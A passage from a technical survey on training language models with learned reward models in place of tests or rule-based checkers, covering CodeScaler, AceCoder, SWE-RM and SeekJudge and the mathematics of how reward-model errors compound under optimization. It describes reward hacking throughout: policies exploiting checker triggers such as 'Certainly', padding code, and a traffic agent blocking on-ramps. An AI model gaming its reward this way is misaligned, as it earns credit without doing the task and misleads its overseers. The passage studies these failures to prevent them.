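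Thin test coverage tends to produce this kind of error, because tests without large inputs miss the same fault every time. A reward model can still improve on those tests if other problems in its training data have large test inputs. It can learn from those problems that brute force usually fails, and then give the flowerbed program a low score. Learning across problems in this way might explain the DeepSeek-Coder-V2 result, although the researchers did not investigate the cause.

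Even when the passes are unpredictable, the advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. A batch of different wrong programs also gets an average reward of 0.2 from the tests, so both rewards push the policy in roughly the same direction, the learned one with less noise. The difference matters more once the policy keeps producing one wrong program that passes, because that program gets 1 from the tests every time but only 0.2 from the network.

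### AceCoder and SWE-RM

*AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards on three starting models. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 20 tests for each programming question, and a stronger code model then wrote a program to answer it. The researchers deleted every test that the program failed, assuming the test was probably wrong. This left 1.38 million tests for about 87,000 questions.

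The reward model started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open code model from Alibaba, and learned from pairs of programs that the same model had written. The better program in each pair passed more than 80% of its tests and beat the other by more than 40 percentage points. The pairs excluded programs that passed no tests, because many had failed through a small syntax error or a missing package, so they contained hardly any completely broken code. The competing reward was 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise.

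| Starting model | Before training | Learned reward | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

The figures are average scores on several programming benchmarks. The only large difference is on the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. On one version of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks, the learned reward lowered the base model's score from 45.8 to 41.9, while test results raised it to 48.6. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking. This is plausible because the reward model had learned from the instruction-trained model's programs and may have misjudged the base model's. Running the tests on the policy's programs throughout training would have helped settle the question.

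They also found that the reward model's performance depends on the model it was built on. The version built on Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 47.7 when choosing the best of 16 programs by Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 41.6 for a version built on Llama. They attribute the difference to the much larger amount of code in Qwen's earlier training. A learned reward can therefore contain much knowledge that did not come from the test results.

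*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to fix reported problems in real software projects. The reward model reads the full record of the agent's work and estimates the probability that the fix passes the tests. With this estimate as the only reward, the agent improved quickly at first but converged less well later, probably because of errors in the estimate. On four other benchmarks, the agent scored within 1.3 points of one trained on test results.

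The best agent used both. With s as the learned score, between 0 and 1, the reward was

- 1 + s if the fix passed the tests
- s if it failed
- s − 0.5 if the agent did not finish

This rule never gives a passing fix a lower reward than a failing one, so the learned score mostly separates attempts with the same test result. The agent solved 54.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, compared with 51.8% with test results alone.

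Shum and colleagues also show that a common way of choosing a reward model, testing how well it picks the best of several attempts, can fail. Two of their models did almost equally well on this test, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one then supported steady training and the other made training collapse. Picking the best attempt depends only on the top score, while training uses all the scores. The model that failed was worse overall at separating good attempts from bad ones, and it was poorly calibrated, meaning its scores did not match the actual frequency of success.

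### How CodeScaler works

CodeScaler reports the most favourable result so far for replacing tests with a learned model. Zhu and colleagues started with DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems, each with at least five tests and an official solution that passes them. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base on the test results for 250 steps and sampled eight programs for each problem.

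They discarded the programs from the first 100 steps. From the rest they formed 52,574 pairs, each with one program that passed every test and one that failed at least one. This data is on-policy, meaning the programs come from a policy in training rather than from unrelated models. The programs vary widely in quality and resemble those the reward model will later score. The method therefore needs a complete training run on test results before the learned reward exists.

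For a problem x with a passing program c⁺ and a failing program c⁻, the network minimises

loss = −log σ(R(x, c⁺) − R(x, c⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard choice for learning from comparisons. It depends only on the difference between two scores, so the network learns a ranking and its scores have no natural zero. The researchers also added pairs in which the worse program was a solution to a different problem, so that the policy could not earn a high score with good but irrelevant code.

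Running tests catches code that does not parse, but a reward model may give such code a high score. CodeScaler therefore has a syntax gate. An ordinary program extracts the code from the policy's answer, rejects answers that split it over several blocks, and checks that the extracted code parses as Python. Answers that fail either check get a reward of 0. The reward model's raw score z can be negative, which could put valid programs below invalid ones, so the reward for valid code is ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive. A raw score of −3 becomes about 0.05, while a score of 10 barely changes. The share of invalid code rose to between 30% and 37% early in training, then fell to about 7% for the 8-billion-parameter policy and 1.3% for a larger one.

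Zhu and colleagues measured the gate's contribution by adding it to Skywork, the general-purpose reward model from which they had built CodeScaler. The average over four benchmarks rose from 29.3 to 32.0. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler, with the gate still in place, raised the average to 38.6, so most of the improvement came from training on the pairs. They did not test CodeScaler without the gate, so the gate's effect on CodeScaler is unknown.

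### Results against test rewards

All the policies in the table trained on the DeepCoder problems. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Reward | 8-billion-parameter policy | 14-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Skywork reward model | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCoder reward model | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Test results | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

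Training with CodeScaler scored higher than training with test results, by 1.55 points on the smaller policy and 4.23 on the larger one, while both other reward models scored lower than test results. Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's advantage to its finer-grained scores. This explanation is reasonable, since pass/fail rewards provide no learning signal when all eight programs fail, but the experiments do not isolate this effect. Without repeated training runs, it is also unclear how much of the 1.55-point gain could be chance.

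Finer labels did not help. With a version that counted a program as good if it passed more than 70% of its tests, the smaller policy averaged 37.94, slightly below its average with the strict version.

A larger run added 20,000 problems without tests, written by GPT-4o. CodeScaler reached 39.60, about a point more than with the original 24,000 problems. Training the policy required no tests in this run, but the reward model had already learned from DeepCoder's tests. With the AceCoder reward model, performance declined throughout training. With Skywork, training collapsed as answers became extremely long and reward scores fell rapidly. Exploitation would normally raise the reward, so the falling scores suggest the optimisation had become unstable.

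The benchmarks also score programs by running tests, but these are separate from the tests used in training, so a policy that had only learned to exploit gaps in DeepCoder's tests would probably not do well on them. They still measure M and not U, since nobody judged whether the programs were readable, secure or correct beyond what the tests cover. One of the four benchmarks, MBPP, consists of short Python exercises, and its ordinary tests are known to be lenient. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the base model trained on test results solved 82.3% of MBPP under the ordinary tests and 69.3% under a stricter set. CodeScaler's largest gain on the 14-billion-parameter policy, 6.16 points, was on MBPP, although scores on the other three benchmarks also rose.

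### Agreement with the tests

Given one program that passes its tests and one that fails, CodeScaler scores the passing one higher 87.9% of the time (an AUROC of 0.879, where random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1). This figure may overstate how well its scores agree with test results on unfamiliar programs, because the researchers measured it on training records from the same model and dataset that supplied the reward model's pairs. The highest-scoring program in a group passed its tests about 80% of the time.

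Incorrect top-scoring programs were on average 28% longer than correct ones and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. Short correct programs often got low scores. One problem was to find the fewest swaps between neighbours that would move all the black balls in a row of black and white balls to the right. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97. A program of 661 characters, many of them in comments, scored 7.53 although it moved the black balls to the left. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference corresponds to 97% confidence that the wrong program is better.

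A policy could in principle exploit this by writing longer code. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues extended the smaller policy's training to 650 steps. The learned score and the share of programs that passed their tests rose together throughout. This is good evidence that exploitation did not dominate over those 650 steps, but it does not rule out exploitation in longer runs or with stronger policies.

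### Knowledge from outside the tests

Besides DeepCoder's test results, CodeScaler drew on Skywork, which was already trained on a large collection of preference data, and on the Qwen3 language model underneath it. Skywork did badly as a reward, so this earlier training was not enough by itself. It may still have helped CodeScaler generalise from about 50,000 pairs, just as AceCoder's reward model did better when it started from a model with more knowledge of code.

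Smaller versions of CodeScaler did not do as well. The one with 1.7 billion parameters led to an average of 35.40, below the 37.01 from test results, and the one with 4 billion reached 37.20. Training a reward model on test results was therefore not enough to beat them, and a large margin required a network that could learn more from each pair or had already learned more before that training. Training a network of the same size on the same pairs, but without Skywork's preference training, would separate these explanations, but Zhu and colleagues did not report such a run.

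The quality of the tests matters too. CodeScaler also beat test results as a reward on two sets of synthetic problems, KodCode and rStarCoder, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. The policy trained on test results relied on machine-generated tests, while CodeScaler had learned from DeepCoder's better tests and so added information that the synthetic tests lacked.

Another experiment shows how much this helped. The researchers trained a second reward model on results from KodCode's tests and used it to train a policy on rStarCoder's problems. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks they report for this run.

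| Reward for training on rStarCoder | Average |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on KodCode's test results | 21.2 |
| rStarCoder's own test results | 22.0 |
| Reward model trained on DeepCoder's test results | 23.7 |

The reward model trained on weaker tests did slightly worse than rStarCoder's own tests. A developer with only weak tests should therefore not expect CodeScaler's gains from a reward model trained on them. A developer with good tests for some problems and none for others is in a better position, because the reward model can apply what it learned from the good tests to the problems that have none.

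### The tenfold speed gain

Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler is about ten times faster than testing at choosing the best of eight finished programs. The testing method, CURE, has to write its own tests first. On 467 problems, CURE spent 979.3 seconds writing tests and 516.7 seconds running them. CodeScaler scored the programs in 146.1 seconds, about 3.5 times faster than running the tests alone.

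Datasets like DeepCoder already include tests, so 3.5 is the more relevant figure for training on them. Even that advantage can shrink if the checks run alongside other parts of training, which is how Guo and colleagues avoided most of the delay.

### SeekJudge and computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software through screenshots, clicks and typing. Their reward usually comes from a rule, written for each task, that checks the application's internal state to see whether the agent succeeded. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced these rules with a learned judge of 9 billion parameters. They trained two agents separately on tasks in the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system.

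When trained with the judge as the reward, the two agents averaged 28.0% and 31.6% on held-out tasks, compared with 22.9% and 30.2% when trained with the native rules. All of these scores were computed with the native rules. The mean gain from using the judge was 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15 estimated from repeated runs. The agents trained on the rules did better on the training tasks, so they may have overfitted to the small number of tasks in each domain.

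The judge learned to reproduce the assessments of two larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, rather than the rules' labels, so this result does not show that an imitation can beat the original. Su and colleagues' reward model for exam questions also learned from a larger model. The rules had a small influence on the reward. The judge gives each attempt several scores, and a simple statistical model converts five of them into one number for the reward. Wan and colleagues fitted that model to about 1,000 attempts that the rules had labelled.

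They checked its influence with one agent on Impress. The agent reached 38.8% with the original conversion, 36.5% with a version fitted to three separate benchmarks, and 30.4% with the rules. One of those benchmarks also takes its labels from rules, so the check reduces the rules' influence but does not remove it. Finer-grained scores do not explain the whole gain, since the judge reached 35.9% when it gave only a yes or no.

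The rules make mistakes. Wan and colleagues compared them with a different judge, built on GPT-5.5, on about 1,000 attempts. The two disagreed on 71, and a person who did not know which verdict was which agreed with the judge on 48 of them. On a separate benchmark of web tasks with human labels, the rules recognised only 55.9% of successful attempts, while SeekJudge recognised 79.2%. But 83.8% of the attempts the rules accepted were real successes, compared with 74.2% for SeekJudge. SeekJudge, the learned judge, therefore missed fewer successes, but a larger share of the attempts it accepted were false positives, which a policy can exploit.

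The researchers also tracked both verdicts while training one agent. The share of attempts accepted by SeekJudge rose by 13.7 points, and the share accepted by the rules rose by 9.5. The 4.2-point difference could be exploitation or real improvements that the rules missed. With an older judge, CUAJudge, acceptance rose by 30.1 points under the judge and only 5.1 under the rules, a difference much harder to explain by mistakes in the rules.

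## Calculating how the two errors combine

CodeScaler ranks a passing program above a failing one 87.9% of the time, but the tests that decide which programs pass are an imperfect guide to correct code. A developer who has measured how well the reward model agrees with the tests, and how well the tests agree with correctness, still has to calculate how well R tracks U. The calculation usually gives a range, which holds only for outputs like those the developer measured, and training changes the outputs.

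### Adding the gaps

For any single output,

U − R = (U − M) + (M − R)

because the two M terms cancel. With the signs reversed, R's total error, R − U, is the metric gap plus the imitation gap.

Suppose M gives the unit test with an empty body a score of 1, while its true worth is 0. The metric gap is +1. If the network scores the test 1.2, the imitation gap is +0.2 and the total error is 1.2. If the network scores it 0.3, the imitation gap is −0.7 and the total error is 0.3, so the score is closer to U even though it matches M less accurately.

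Gaps add when their signs match and cancel when their signs differ, as when a network averages out random noise in its labels.

Over a set of outputs, the mean squared error is

E[(R − U)²] = E[(M − U)²] + E[(R − M)²] + 2E[(M − U)(R − M)]

Suppose the typical (root-mean-square) metric gap is 0.4 and the typical imitation gap is 0.3. If the gaps are unrelated, so that the last term is zero, the typical total error is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. If the gaps are always proportional to each other, the total is 0.7 when they have the same sign and 0.1 when they have opposite signs. Running M and R on more outputs can't narrow this range, because the last term contains U.

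The E in these formulas is an average over a set of outputs, usually ones the policy wrote before training. Optimising against a fixed R does not change the gaps on each output, but it changes how often the policy produces that output. It favours high values of R, so among equally good outputs it favours those with the largest total error. Suppose a policy writes sixteen equally good outputs, and R's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The average error over all sixteen is about zero, but the top-scoring output has an expected error of about +0.88.

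More data from the starting policy does not necessarily solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs is an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, meaning it need not approach the right answer however large the dataset grows.

### Chaining two correlations

U and M are rarely on the same scale, so researchers often report a correlation instead of an average gap. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two scores follow a straight-line relationship, whatever their units. Let a be the correlation between U and M, and b the correlation between M and R.

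To find the correlation between U and R, rescale all three scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, and split U and R into a part that M predicts and a remainder:

U = aM + √(1 − a²) · P

R = bM + √(1 − b²) · Q

P and Q also have mean 0 and variance 1, and neither correlates with M. Multiplying the two lines and averaging removes the terms in MP and MQ, which leaves

corr(U, R) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · corr(P, Q)

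Since corr(P, Q) lies between −1 and 1, corr(U, R) lies within ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). A post on the forum LessWrong, *when is correlation transitive*, gives this proof and shows that corr(U, R) can reach both ends of this range for any a and b.

| corr(U, M) | corr(M, R) | Lowest corr(U, R) | Product ab | Highest corr(U, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
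| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

With two correlations of 0.7, R may have no positive relationship with U. For positive a and b, the low end of the range is above zero only when a² + b² is greater than 1, and 0.7² + 0.7² is 0.98. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, work out which pairs of correlations guarantee a chosen third one. If the metric's correlation with U is 0.9 and the developer wants to guarantee that R's is at least 0.8, the network needs a correlation of about 0.982 with the metric.

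The product ab is correct when corr(P, Q) is zero, meaning that whatever moves R away from M has no linear relationship with whatever moves U away from M. The LessWrong post shows that ab is also the average answer if the three variables are random apart from the two known correlations, so it is a fair guess if you know nothing else about them.

A reward model takes the output itself as input, so its score can depend on features that M ignores and people care about. If it was built on a model that already encoded a lot of information about good code, corr(P, Q) may well be positive. If it has learned to score long answers higher and people dislike padding, corr(P, Q) may be negative. A developer needs some measurements of U to determine the sign.

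### Chaining two pass/fail scores

For pass/fail scores, the true-positive rate is the share of good outputs that a scorer accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts. Youden's index, J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (it is unrelated to the average score J(θ) used earlier). A perfect scorer has J = 1, a coin flip has J = 0, and a scorer that accepts a larger share of bad outputs than of good ones has a negative J.

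Suppose M accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, so its J is 0.70. R accepts 95% of the outputs that M accepts and 10% of those that M rejects, so its J measured against M is 0.85. If R's errors depend only on M's verdict, then R accepts

- good outputs at a rate of 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865
- bad outputs at a rate of 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.27

The difference is 0.595, which is exactly 0.70 × 0.85. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, give the formula behind this. An imperfect checker's average verdict equals its false-positive rate plus J times the true verdict. Applying the formula once for M and once for R gives

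P(R accepts) = FPR_R + J_R · P(M accepts)

P(M accepts) is higher for good outputs than for bad ones by J_M, so P(R accepts) is higher by J_R · J_M.

The product fails when R's errors also depend on whether the output is actually good. Suppose M accepts 1,100 outputs and rejects 900 from a set of 1,000 good outputs and 1,000 bad ones. R disagrees with M on 5% of the accepted outputs (55) and 10% of the rejected ones (90), but those 145 disagreements could be on good outputs or bad ones.

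| Where R disagrees with M | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, given M's verdict | 86.5% | 27.0% | 0.595 |
| Only where M is wrong | 99.0% | 14.5% | 0.845 |
| Only where M is right | 84.5% | 29.0% | 0.555 |

R agrees with M equally often in all three rows, but it is more accurate than M in the middle row and less accurate in the other two. The random case is close to the worst case because M is usually right, so a random disagreement with M is usually a mistake.

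A different problem arises when R's errors depend on a recognisable feature of the output. A false-positive rate of 10% against M could mean that R accepts each output M rejects with probability 0.1, or that R always accepts one kind of bad output, which makes up a tenth of those M rejects. A policy can't exploit random errors, but it can learn to write more of the kind that R always accepts. If all the outputs M rejects were of that kind, R's J against M would fall from 0.85 to −0.05.

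### How optimisation magnifies a rare error

The KL penalty gives a way to calculate how far a policy will move towards such outputs. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy produces output y, and π(y) for the trained policy's probability. Training with the penalty tries to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The probabilities must sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = constant, and therefore

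π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the starting policy with every output reweighted by exp(R/β). *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this an exponential tilt, and points out that it moves the policy away from the distribution on which the reward model learned.

Since R is U plus the two gaps, the weight splits into three factors:

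exp(R/β) = exp(U/β) · exp(metric gap/β) · exp(imitation gap/β)

When two gaps add together in the score, their effects on an output's weight multiply. At β = 0.25, one gap of 0.5 multiplies the weight by 7.4, and two such gaps multiply it by 55. At β = 0.1, one gap multiplies it by 148, and two multiply it by about 22,000.

This lets a very rare error dominate. Suppose one kind of output, the exploit, makes up 0.1% of what the starting policy writes. M scores it 0 and R scores it 2, while both score every other output 1. R's mean squared error is then 0.001 × (2 − 0)² = 0.004, all of it from the exploit.

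| Policy | Share of exploits | Average R | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 5.2% | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 95.7% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

An exploit with starting share q makes up half of the optimised policy's outputs when its advantage in R over the other outputs equals β · ln((1 − q)/q). For q = 0.001 that is 6.9β, so an advantage of 1 is enough once β falls to about 0.145. The share changes quickly near this point, so a developer who lowers β to gain a little more reward may go from almost no harm at one setting to a policy dominated by the exploit at the next.

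If the metric M had been the reward, the exploit would have shrunk to about 0.002% of outputs at β = 0.25. But the exploit would dominate the outputs just as much with a reward model that matched M exactly if M itself scored the exploit 2 and its true value were 0.

Validation may not reveal the problem. A random sample of 1,000 outputs from the starting policy has a 37% chance of containing no exploits. Training draws many more outputs. With eight for each of 1,000 prompts, the policy would write the exploit about eight times in its first pass, and R would reward it each time.

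The formula describes the optimum, but a real training run may stop before reaching it or may never sample the exploit. The example is also pessimistic because it treats all the other outputs as equal, when ordinary outputs that both M and R score highly would compete with the exploit.

### Low training error and high regret

Regret is the best possible policy's score minus the trained policy's score. The example shows that a low mean squared error doesn't ensure low regret, and it works for any error above zero. If the exploit's starting share is ε/4 for some small ε, the mean squared error is exactly ε, and without a KL penalty the best policy under R writes only exploits.

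Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For any fixed expected error, there are data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. They show that similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a starting policy. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low worst-case regret.

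The mean squared error (MSE) may have to be very small to count as "sufficiently low". If the set of possible outputs is finite and the rarest has probability p in the data, the squared error on any one output is at most MSE/p, so the largest imitation gap, δ, is at most √(MSE/p). A policy that is optimal under R can lose at most 2δ in M, because R may score the chosen policy up to δ too high and the best one up to δ too low. With p = 0.001, this bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 only if the MSE is no more than 0.0000025, about 1,600 times lower than in the example.

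Language models cannot realistically meet this condition. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) count more than 10^2000 possible texts for a reward model they examined, so some texts must have probabilities below 10^−2000. The guarantee also covers only M. For U, the worst-case gaps add, so the regret can be as large as twice the sum of the largest metric gap and the largest imitation gap.

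### What a correlation can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a weaker condition that developers can more realistically meet. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

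One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow around them. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated in ordinary driving. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the original correlation contained almost no information about it.

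Their theorem limits the damage according to how far the policy moves. They measure the distance with the χ² divergence, which for a model that writes a single response is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. Write ΔU and ΔR for the changes in average U and R between the base policy and the new one, and σ_U and σ_R for the standard deviations of the two scores under the base policy. Then

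ΔU/σ_U ≥ (1/r) · [ΔR/σ_R − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The theorem requires that the base policy could produce every output the new policy produces. The errors need not be independent or follow any particular distribution. The main step of the proof is an inequality that applies to any error. Moving from the base policy to the new one can change the error's average by at most the square root of the product of χ² and the error's mean square on the base policy's outputs. If the error is small on those outputs, the policy can therefore move some distance without much harm, but the possible harm grows as it moves further.

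A variation on the exploit example illustrates the theorem, with M as the true reward. In the original, the correlation between M and R is −1 because only the exploit differs from the rest. If half of the ordinary outputs instead score 0.8 and the other half 1.2, with M and R still in full agreement about them, the correlation becomes 0.95, which would satisfy most developers.

| Optimum | Share of exploits | Change in M that the theorem guarantees | Actual change in M |
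|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 3.9% | At least +0.42 | +0.44 |
| β = 0.1 | 85% | At least −4.18 | −4.08 |

The changes are in standard deviations of M under the starting policy. At β = 0.25 the theorem guarantees an improvement, and M does improve despite the exploits. At β = 0.1 the theorem gives no useful guarantee, and M collapses. A developer could calculate the guarantee from r, R's scores and the probabilities that the two policies assign to each output.

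To apply the theorem to U, the developer needs r, the correlation between U and R, which is uncertain in the chain. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed improvement is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. For a metric used directly, with a correlation of 0.9, that second factor is 0.63. Adding a network whose correlation with the metric is also 0.9 lowers the factor to 0.51 if the correlations multiply, and to 0.35 if r is at the bottom of its possible range.

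The theorem gives only a lower bound, and Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. They recommend penalising χ² instead of the KL divergence, because χ² grows much more when a policy makes rare outputs common. In the variation above, raising the exploit from 0.1% to 85% of outputs adds about 6 to the KL divergence and about 730 to χ². The practical advantage for language models looks small so far. In a test that used a large reward model in place of U, the best policy with a χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the best with a KL penalty scored 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty.

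### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues write the learned score as R = U + X, where X is the total error. In their analysis, whether a KL penalty can protect U at all depends on how quickly extreme values of X become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), and light-tailed otherwise.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the score R is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average R and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Such a policy only has to give a small share of its outputs enormous scores. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, so that scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their share to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the share of scores above 100,000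 to 0.01% also adds at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.002. If the chance of a score above x were e^(−x), the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases, so aiming for higher scores would not reduce it.

When the heavy tail comes from the error and U is light-tailed, policies like these gain almost nothing in U. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training might find a different one.

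They also prove that if X and U are both light-tailed, X is independent of U, and U has no upper limit, then the average U of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The result requires independence, not just errors that average zero at every level of U. Suppose U follows a standard normal distribution, and R makes large errors on outputs with U between −1 and 1 but none on the rest. The highest values of R then nearly all come from outputs in that range with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher R leaves the average U at no more than 1.

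A reward model's errors probably do depend on the output's quality, since both depend on what the output contains. Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence is why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under optimisation even though reward models seem light-tailed. In their tests, the scores of two open reward models on tens of thousands of sampled texts were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for adversarial texts with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence by 13 and the average reward by less than 0.03.

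Many programmatic metrics have a fixed range, which rules out a heavy tail in M, and a developer can clip R to the same range. In the first exploit example, clipping R at 1 would have removed the exploit's entire advantage. But an exploit can still dominate the policy when scores are bounded. If ordinary outputs score 0.5 and R gives the exploit 1, the exploit gets 96% of the policy's probability at β = 0.05.

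### Learning from noisy verifiers

Recent work on pass/fail rewards explains what J means for training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO as a competition between good and bad kinds of answer to a prompt. If p is the share of bad answers, then in the simplest version it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J decides everything. When J is positive, the bad answers die out, and when it is negative they take over. At zero, the policy drifts. Errors in the verifier slow learning by a factor of roughly 1/J but don't change where it ends, hence the paper's title.

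For the pass/fail chain above, this predicts that training takes about 1.4 times as long with M as with a perfect verifier, and about 1.7 times as long with R. Replacing M with R would lengthen training by about 18%, which a developer with a slow metric might accept.

The prediction relies on two strong assumptions, one of which is that there is no KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi explain that with a penalty, the policy settles at a point that depends on J, so longer training does not necessarily make up for a lower J. The exponential weighting gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If the errors are random, a good answer's expected reward exceeds a bad one's by J, so the optimum multiplies the odds of a good answer by exp(J/β). Starting from 50% good answers at β = 0.25, the optimum has 98% good answers with a perfect verifier, 94% with M and 92% with R.

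The other assumption is that all bad answers are equally likely to be accepted, and all good answers are equally likely to be rejected. Experiments that flip rewards at random satisfy this assumption by design, and their results mostly support the theory. Rad and colleagues found the predicted change at J = 0 when they trained a small model to write Python. Accuracy was 20.8% without errors. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, so accuracy did not depend on J alone within the length of their runs. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Llama model collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4.

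A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes a way to adjust the training signal so that random flips no longer bias it. The developer would need human judges to measure the metric's error rates against U, and the correction again assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested what happens without that assumption. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using an exact checker with deliberately added faults. Random errors delayed learning, as the theory predicts. A fault that rejected correct answers in a certain format also delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

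Faults that made the checker accept wrong answers were much worse. One version of the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. But because nearly every answer earned the reward, it stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under the exact checker. Another version accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write something like a Python program followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

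According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss in these experiments tracks the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the reward advantage it brings. The exploit's share in the exponential formula depends on the same two quantities. The average error rate is a much weaker predictor. Egashira and colleagues found total collapse with a very low initial false-positive rate. They also found that one faulty checker caused a collapse, while another with a strictly higher error rate only stopped the model from improving further.

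Systematic false positives do not always lead to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the natural mistakes of a weak test suite for short Python exercises, where J was positive. In three model families, training did not increase the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, and in one family the share fell. Accuracy on held-out problems barely fell. Yet close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and it was concentrated on tasks that a static audit of the tests could identify in advance. Averaging J over the whole suite would have hidden those tasks.

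## Optimising against a learned model that is never updated

Developers train a fixed reward model once, before optimisation, and then leave it unchanged. When a policy trains against a fixed imitation of a metric, the predicted and true scores typically rise together at first. The true score then peaks and falls, while the prediction keeps rising.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out when an idealised learner trained against a fixed, imperfect verifier will earn more reward while becoming less correct. It also reproduces this pattern in a language model.

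### Why the true score turns down

One cause is that the policy's outputs shift away from the reward model's training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, even though extra words stop helping beyond some length.

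Suppose the metric scores an answer of length x, in arbitrary units, as 2x − x². The score is highest at x = 1, but the starting policy's answers have lengths spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The best-fitting straight line for their scores is R = 1.5x + 0.04, and its error on those answers is at most about 0.04.

| Length | Metric's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (in the training data) | 0.44 | 0.42 |
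| 0.5 (edge of the training data) | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 3.04 |

The learned score favours longer answers at every length, so training carries the policy straight past the best one.

Random noise in the predictions would not cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for the learned score still improves the true one. The true gain is a fixed fraction of the predicted gain:

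Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

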